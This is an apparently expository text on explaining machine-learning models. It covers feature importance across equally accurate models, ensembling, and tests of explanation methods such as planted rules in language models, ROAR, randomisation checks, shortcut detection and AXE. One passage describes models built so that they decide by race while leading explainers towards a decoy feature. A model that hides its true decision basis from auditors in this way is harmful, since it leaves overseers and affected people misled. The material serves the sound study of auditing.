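Researchers disagree about what to report when good models rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues report the range of each feature's importance across all models in a chosen class whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin, but this range can be too wide to support any conclusion. Genomics researchers commonly average or pool the importance scores of many models, as does the Rashomon importance distribution. Paillard and colleagues argue that analysts should instead average the models' predictions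 and explain the resulting ensemble as one model.

Their argument is about the importance a feature would have for the best possible predictor. As in Zhao and Williamson's formula, the error in a LOCO score is the excess risk of the model without the feature minus the excess risk of the full model, plus sampling error.

Averaging the scores of many models can reduce the sampling error, but it does not change the average excess risk. Averaging the models' predictions can lower the excess risk. For any convex loss, an ensemble's excess risk is at most the average of its members', and for squared error it is strictly lower if the members' predictions differ. The same reasoning applies to SAGE. Ensembles help most with flexible models, whose score errors come mainly from excess risk.

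For squared error, they also derive how much an ensemble helps. If B models have outputs with correlation c, the error in the ensemble's LOCO score is c + (1 − c)/B times the error of the averaged scores, apart from sampling error. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.55. The result holds only if the systematic errors of the models with and without the feature cancel, and they may not if one kind of model fits worse than the other.

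They expect averaging the predictions to have much less advantage over averaging the scores for conditional and permutation importance, which evaluate the same model on both the original and altered inputs. The excess risk appears in both evaluations and cancels, leaving an error that depends linearly on the model's mistakes. Averaging the scores reduces this error as much as averaging the predictions does.

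We can check this in the two-feature example with the models 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ and 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂, whose average is exactly the best model, X₁. For LOCO, we assume that each model retrained without a feature is the best possible model without that feature.

| Scores of X₁ and X₂ | True values | Average of the two models' scores | Score of their ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.19 and 0 | 0.14 and −0.05 | 0.19 and 0 |
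| Conditional | 0.38 and 0 | 0.38 and 0 | 0.38 and 0 |
| Permutation | 2 and 0 | 2.45 and 0.45 | 2 and 0 |

LOCO and conditional importance behave as the theory predicts, but permutation importance does not. The excess risk cancels only if the altered inputs have the same distribution as the originals, and shuffling a correlated feature changes that distribution. Each of these two models has an excess risk of 0.05 on real data and 0.5 on shuffled data, so most of the excess risk on shuffled data remains in the score. Paillard and colleagues found that ensembles barely improved permutation importance in their simulations, but the features there had correlations of at most 0.3. Explaining an ensemble can help a great deal when features are strongly correlated.

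The example makes ensembles look more effective than they usually are, because the two models' mistakes are exact opposites and cancel out when averaged. Models trained on similar data share many of their mistakes, and averaging does not remove those.

### The UK Biobank test

Paillard and colleagues tried their approach on data from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They predicted body mass index from 50 blood proteins, chosen from 2,922 because they had the strongest linear associations with it. Ten boosted tree models, each trained on a resampled dataset with different settings, had an average R² of 0.54, and their ensemble had an R² of 0.62.

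Both ways of computing LOCO importance identified proteins with well-known links to body fat, such as leptin. The results differed for two others, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, whose levels earlier studies had linked to insulin and fat mass. Both had clear scores in the ensemble, but when the researchers averaged the ten models' scores instead, the error bars largely overlapped zero.

The biological evidence makes the ensemble's result plausible, but nobody knows the true importance of these proteins. The test is also not a fair comparison with methods based on Rashomon sets. The ten models had very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and on average they were much less accurate than the ensemble. A Rashomon set would have excluded the least accurate models, so their scores would not have been included in the average.

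A smaller test on breast cancer data is more informative because the relevant genes are partly known. It used 50 genes, ten of which earlier research had identified as drivers of the cancer's subtypes. Paillard and colleagues shuffled the values of the other 40 among the 572 patients so that they carried no information about the subtype. The ensemble's ranking recovered the ten drivers faster than the averaged scores did, for both neural networks and logistic regression.

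An ensemble also avoids one problem with the averaged gene panels, because its explanation describes an actual model whose accuracy people can test. But the problem of the grid remains, since someone still has to choose which models to include. An ensemble of weakly penalised models may well miss HMGCS2 too.

### When the question is about one deployed model

All of this assumes that the analyst wants to learn about the world, for which the best possible predictor is a sensible target. An auditor of the bank has a different target. Suppose the bank trains ten trees, and random tie-breaking makes five of them use card limits and five use income. An explanation of the ensemble would say that both features matter. If the bank then deploys one of the trees that use card limits, that explanation is wrong about every decision in which income is supposed to play a part. Averaging the ten trees'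 scores would mislead the auditor in the same way. (If the bank deploys the ensemble itself, the ensemble's explanation is the right one.)

An auditor of a single tree should explain that tree, but the Rashomon set is still useful for judging whether the bank had a choice. A regulator who objects to the use of card limits can point to a tree in the set that uses income instead and is exactly as accurate on the home region's borrowers.

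## Checking whether a global explanation is right

A regulator who receives the bank's explanation of its deployed tree must still decide whether to believe it. Several kinds of test can help, but they establish very different things.

| Test | What a failure proves | What a success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a behaviour and see whether the method finds it | The method misses some behaviours of this kind | The method can find behaviours of this kind |
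| Alter a feature and compare the outputs with the explanation's prediction | The explanation is wrong about this model | The explanation is right about these changes to these inputs |
| Randomise the model or the labels | The method's results don't depend on what the model learned, at least on this task | Very little |
| Predict the outputs from the features the explanation names | The explanation leaves out something that matters | The named features carry enough information, whether or not the model uses them |
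| Ask people to use the explanation | These readers can't use it | These readers can use it, even if it is wrong |

### Known answers

Nobody knows the right explanation of a real model in advance, so researchers build test cases where the right explanation is known. The easiest way is to generate data from a formula and check whether a method ranks the formula's features first. But a model trained on that data may have learned something other than the formula. In the two-feature example, the formula is Y = X₁ + ε, while ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 learned 0.725X₁ + 0.225X₂. The test would score a method that missed X₂ higher than one that correctly reported that the model uses it.

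Real data has the same problem. *UNMASK* describes a search for surface patterns in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten patterns that were clearly associated with a label. The language model BERT used nine of them and the similar model RoBERTa used six, though both were trained on the same data. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though it raised the odds of its label tenfold.

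A better answer key comes from a model whose behaviour the researcher has controlled directly. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules in five language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 70B, and tested whether global methods could recover them:

1. Collect thousands of topics about climate, health and gender equality.
2. Have the model rate each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common it is and how positively people write about it.
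3. Ask the model to explain each topic. If the topic's ratings meet a chosen condition, add an instruction, for example to write only one sentence.
4. Score each answer for length, readability, subjectivity and four other qualities.
5. Give the ratings and scores to the global methods as an ordinary table, and see whether they find the condition.

The simplest condition depended on how common the topic was. A harder one combined rarity with positivity, and the hardest also required convoluted language when the topic's interdisciplinarity rating was 1, 3 or 5. Each model had 14 rules, counting each affected score separately, for a total of 70.

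Sovrano compared a decision-tree surrogate, RuleFit, and a new method called RuleSHAP. RuleFit collects rules from many boosted trees and uses a lasso to discard most of them. RuleSHAP uses global SHAP scores to steer RuleFit towards the features that matter most. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one.

| Method | One property | Two properties | Two properties plus scattered values of a third | All rules |
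|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RuleFit | 40% | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| RuleSHAP | 67% | 72% | 40% | 57% |

RuleSHAP is a real improvement, but 57% is not high for a test this favourable. The methods received a table that already contained every property in the planted rules, which an auditor can't count on having. They also produced far too many rules. RuleSHAP returned 2,316 for GPT-4o, and someone who didn't know the planted rules couldn't tell whether the first one was right.

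The same study gives a reason to be cautious about relying on fidelity. Sovrano also checked whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted rule, even if the two were worded differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. Although the two methods selected the right topics about equally well, RuleSHAP named the right condition almost twice as often. Most of the incorrect rules were close to the planted rule but had at least one wrong property or threshold.

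Instructing a model to follow a rule also doesn't guarantee that it will. Under the simplest rule, the correlation between how common a topic was and how long the answer was, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. A method that missed the rule in the Llama model may therefore have described the model's behaviour accurately. Because these rules came from instructions, the results also provide little evidence about habits that a model acquires in training.

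Sparse autoencoders can also reproduce much of a model's activations without finding most of the features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known features. Three of the four leading designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Altering a feature

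An explanation of a deployed model implies predictions about its outputs, and anyone who can run the model can test them. The tester writes down a prediction, changes only one feature, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. It helps to include changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right.

The bank's tree approves an applicant with an income of 36,000, a card limit of 9,000 and no bankruptcy. If the tree uses the limit, lowering the limit to 7,000 should produce a refusal, while lowering the income to 28,000 instead should change nothing. If it uses income, the reverse should happen. Both explanations give the same predictions for all real applicants from the home region, so only an invented applicant can show which is right. For the same reason, a surrogate's high fidelity on real applicants can't replace this test.

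The spider webs and yellow squares in the ModelDiff experiments were interventions of this kind. Altering one thing at a time is harder with text. In the *UNMASK* procedure, a language model rewrites a passage until a pattern disappears. A program then checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label still applies. The procedure counts the classifier as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

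The rewrites can still change more than the pattern being tested. When several patterns occur together, the language model removes them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each one's effect. On a collection of online comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together, but one failed for BERT when removed alone.

The conclusion also depends on what the edit preserves. On two collections of film reviews, *UNMASK* reports that a BERT classifier depended on none of the 13 word patterns tested, though all of them predicted the reviews' sentiment. The rewrites had to keep the sentiment, presumably by expressing it in other words. So the result shows only that the classifier didn't need those particular words, not that it ignores sentiment words.

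The objection to shuffling applies here too, since no applicant in the home region earns 36,000 and has a limit of 7,000. But the tester chooses each altered input and can say what it represents, in this case the kind of applicant the bank will meet in its new region.

### Removing features and retraining

Another popular test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how far accuracy falls. But deletion also makes the inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and the model may fail for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018; not the Hooker who criticised permutation importance) measured how much this matters. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with the average colour, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained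 on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

Their solution was remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which they used on saliency maps. A saliency map scores every pixel of one image by how much it seems to affect the output. Saliency maps are local explanations, but ROAR averages over a whole dataset and would work equally well for a global ranking of columns.

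1. Train a network, and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time.
4. Compare the result with a random ranking. A good ranking should lower accuracy more.

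The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, three widely used methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did no better than random. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

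The main objection, which also applies to LOCO, is that the retrained network is not the one the explanation was about. *GANMEX* (2020) says that a score from a series of retrained models mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than the features the original model uses. For the bank's tree, an explanation that correctly names the card limit would fail the test, because a tree retrained without limits would use income and be just as accurate.

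Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs very likely informed the original too. For algorithms that ignore some features, they recommend masking the ignored ones before retraining. That would work in the bank's case, because we can see from the tree that it doesn't use income. With a neural network, though, people usually want an explanation in order to find out which features it ignores.

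Even a fall in accuracy can be misleading. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give an example with two independent yes-or-no features, where the label equals the first. A procedure that always ranks the first feature higher, without looking at the model, gets the best possible score. They then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring can't add any information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

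The shape of the deleted region seems to be responsible. On bird photographs, retrained networks scored 71% after losing a random half of the pixels but 28% after losing a random rectangle of the same size, although neither deletion depends on the network. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best-performing methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may come from removing compact regions. ROAR is a reasonable way to look for informative features in a dataset, but it is poorly suited to auditing a particular model.

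### Randomised models and labels

Controls take less work than planted behaviours and can rule a method out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps hardly differ, they can't be showing what the network learned.

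Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost at once, but someone judging the maps by eye would have missed the change because the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

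*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. It describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests as well as plain gradients did. Its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. The results probably differ because, when an image contains only one object, a good map and a crude edge map will both outline it. The earlier failures are therefore evidence against the method on a particular kind of image, and perhaps not in general.

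Passing both controls is even weaker evidence about whether an explanation is right. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless random picture would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

The label control also works for tabular data. The bank could shuffle the repayment column, retrain the model and recompute the importance scores. On test data, permutation importance should fall to about zero, because the new model can't predict repayment and shuffling a feature therefore barely changes its accuracy. Mean absolute SHAP may stay high, because a model that has memorised noise still produces varied outputs.

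The same idea casts doubt on a common way of judging sparse autoencoders for language models, in which another model labels each feature and rates how well the label fits. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from a random transformer score about as well as features from a trained one. One explanation it considers is that a random network largely preserves structure already present in the text. If so, a clear label such as "legal terms" may describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

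Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead.

| Test | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because steering is the usual check on a feature's label. A successful steering test still shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the autoencoder found that direction through training.

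### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Demonstrations of explanation methods often begin with a shortcut the demonstrator already knows about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the more realistic case, in which the shortcut is unknown. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they created a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images.

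To check that planting the signal had worked, the researchers added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the planted class. If more than 85% moved, they classed the network as a shortcut model. They used a network as a normal model if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class.

When the researchers knew what to look for, saliency maps usually showed a network's reliance on the tag or the stripes. The maps were poor at revealing the blur. They also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag for normal networks that ignored it. TCAV, which tests concepts that the analyst supplies, detected the tag and stripes when these were among the concepts. When given only medical concepts, it showed no significant difference between shortcut models and normal ones.

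The saliency results for unknown signals are less clear-cut than the paper's title. On hand X-rays without a tag, the maps for the shortcut and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four methods, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. But a practitioner has no normal network to compare with, and wouldn't know that the difference came from a hospital tag.

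The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
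| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Explanations made the others more doubtful, but their median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale. Reviewers this undecided would probably not reject a faulty medical model.

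*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation and reaches the milder conclusion that some may be effective against unknown shortcuts. The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest, since neither paper says that explanations reliably reveal such shortcuts.

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, avoids the problem by having a language model read training examples without their labels and propose candidate patterns as short programs. Statistical tests discard patterns not associated with a label, and interventions then check whether the classifier uses the rest. On the online comments, where the task was to detect toxicity, the search recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female". The ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults, so a list of them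 recovered none of the eight groups.

This approach is better than inspecting explanations in the hope of noticing something, but it requires access to the training data and finds only patterns that a short program can detect. It would miss a shortcut based on tone or writing style, the closest equivalent in text to a blurred background.

### Judging an explanation without an answer key

When there is no known correct explanation to compare with, people tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, a third of which offered only anecdotes as evidence. Judging an explanation by whether it makes sense measures its plausibility, which depends on readers' expectations as much as on the model. It doesn't measure fidelity, which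 depends only on how well the explanation matches what the model does.

An explanation's plausibility can conflict with its accuracy. A doctor would have rejected "asthma lowers the risk of death" as an explanation of the pneumonia model, but it correctly described the faulty pattern the model had learned. A loan officer would readily believe that the bank's tree uses income, but it doesn't. If developers choose explanation methods for plausibility, they will tend to discard the explanations that reveal a model's faults.

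Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for judging local explanations:

- The explanation should depend on the input it explains.
- It should depend on the model it explains.
- It should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

A global explanation doesn't have to meet the first, but the other two still matter. The second rules out comparing every model's explanation with the same fixed answer. Even a linear model's own coefficients are a poor standard if the comparison uses only their order, because weights of 0.99 and 0.01 then rank the features the same way as weights of 0.99 and 0.98. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, add that a fixed answer rewards the same explanation for every model in a Rashomon set. This hides the differences that someone choosing between those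 models needs to see.

Their own test, AXE, asks whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. For each example, take the top n features in its explanation.
2. Find the k other examples most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the example from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report how often the prediction is right.

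Suppose the data forms four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model returns 1 whenever X₁ is positive. For the example at (2, 2), the neighbours on X₁ all have output 1, so an explanation that ranks X₁ first gets a score near 1. The neighbours on X₂ have a mixture of outputs, some 1 and some 0, so ranking X₂ first gets about 0.5. A test that changes X₁ slightly couldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the output would stay the same.

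A developer can also build a model that misleads an explainer about which features the model uses. Rawal and colleagues tried AXE on ten such models, all of which decided by a protected attribute such as race. Explanations that named the attribute scored between 0.95 and 1, and those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so AXE ranked the correct explanation higher for all ten models. An older test, which measures how much the output changes when someone alters the features an explanation ranks highest, failed on three of the ten. Another older test alters the features ranked lowest, which should change the output little if the explanation is good, and it failed on seven.

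This is a strong result, but the decoys were fairly poor predictors of the models' outputs. In the bank's home region, AXE would give income and card limit the same score, because applicants with similar incomes have similar limits and therefore get the same decision. The second and third principles conflict here. Under the second, the two trees' explanations should differ, because one tree uses income and the other uses card limit. Under the third, the explanations should be the same, because the trees agree on all real data. AXE follows the third principle, so an auditor who needs to know which feature the tree uses has to alter the inputs.

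Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for local explanations. A global ranking gives every input the same top features, so AXE reduces to the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour surrogate that uses only those features.

### Tests with people

A correct explanation doesn't help readers who misunderstand it. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared global and local explanations in a study of 50 people recruited online. The models were small decision trees that predicted coronary heart disease. A local explanation gave the rule that applied to one patient, while a global one listed every rule for high risk and marked the one that applied.

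Each participant saw five patients, each with a different explanation: SHAP, easy local, hard local, easy global and hard global. The easy trees had 6 possible outcomes and the hard ones 9 or 10. Before and after reading each explanation, participants marked the features they thought the model used. They also rated how complete, understandable and wordy each explanation was.

Most participants preferred global explanations, though a smaller group clearly preferred local ones. With the harder trees, participants made more mistakes about which features mattered, but rated the explanations about as complete and understandable as those for the easier trees. People can't reliably tell when they have misunderstood an explanation, so asking them whether it is clear isn't enough.

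The study doesn't establish whether people understand global or local explanations better. Each type came with a different tree, and the correct answer was every feature in the tree for a global explanation but only the features on one path for a local one. Participants also rated whether they could tell how the model would treat another patient, but they didn't have to make that prediction.

*Best of both worlds* (2021) tested how well people could predict an image model's answers. Its 78 participants saw no explanation, a global one, or both a global and a local one. Those who saw both were right 82% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the global one. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, each with 30 people, of a system that recommends research papers. Having both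 types seemed to help people explain how to improve the recommendations, but a global explanation alone seemed better for spotting wrong recommendations efficiently.

So the best choice depends on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds a plausible pattern in the conflicting results. Global explanations helped with predicting outcomes, such as the risk of reoffending, from recorded variables, but they just added work when users could check an answer by reading the text in front of them.

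A false explanation can also pass a prediction test. Someone who believed that the bank's tree uses income would predict every decision in the home region correctly. The test can expose this error only if it includes applicants whose incomes and card limits point to different decisions.

### What to report

A published explanation should give its readers enough detail to repeat the work and to see what could be wrong with it:

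- Question: whether the explanation describes one deployed model, the models an algorithm tends to produce, or the world.
- Measure: the exact definition, including the loss and how the method removes a feature.
- Data: the population, the number of examples, and whether any of them separate the correlated features.
- Seeds: the number of training runs and the spread between them. For a single deployed model, the number of shuffles and a confidence interval.
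- Margin: how much worse than the best a model may be and still count as equally good, which model classes the search covered, and the resulting range of reliance.
- Tests: each prediction, written down before the test, with its result, including the failures.

Most common failures leave a sign that a reader can ask about.

| Failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Impossible inputs inflate an importance score | Most of the rise in loss comes from combinations of values that never occur in the data |
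| Correlated features hide each other | Each scores near zero alone, but removing both makes predictions much worse |
| An average hides an interaction | The feature has a flat curve and a high permutation score |
| A surrogate uses the wrong feature | Its fidelity falls on inputs where correlated features disagree |
| A claim about an algorithm rests on one lucky run | The ranking changes with the seed |
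| The model relies on a shortcut | Accuracy falls on examples where the feature and the label disagree |
| The method ignores what the model learned | The explanation hardly changes when someone randomises the weights |
| The explanation is plausible but false | Altering the named feature leaves the outputs unchanged |
| The label of an internal feature claims too much | Features from a random baseline score about as well |
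| The blamed training examples are not the cause | The behaviour persists after retraining without them |
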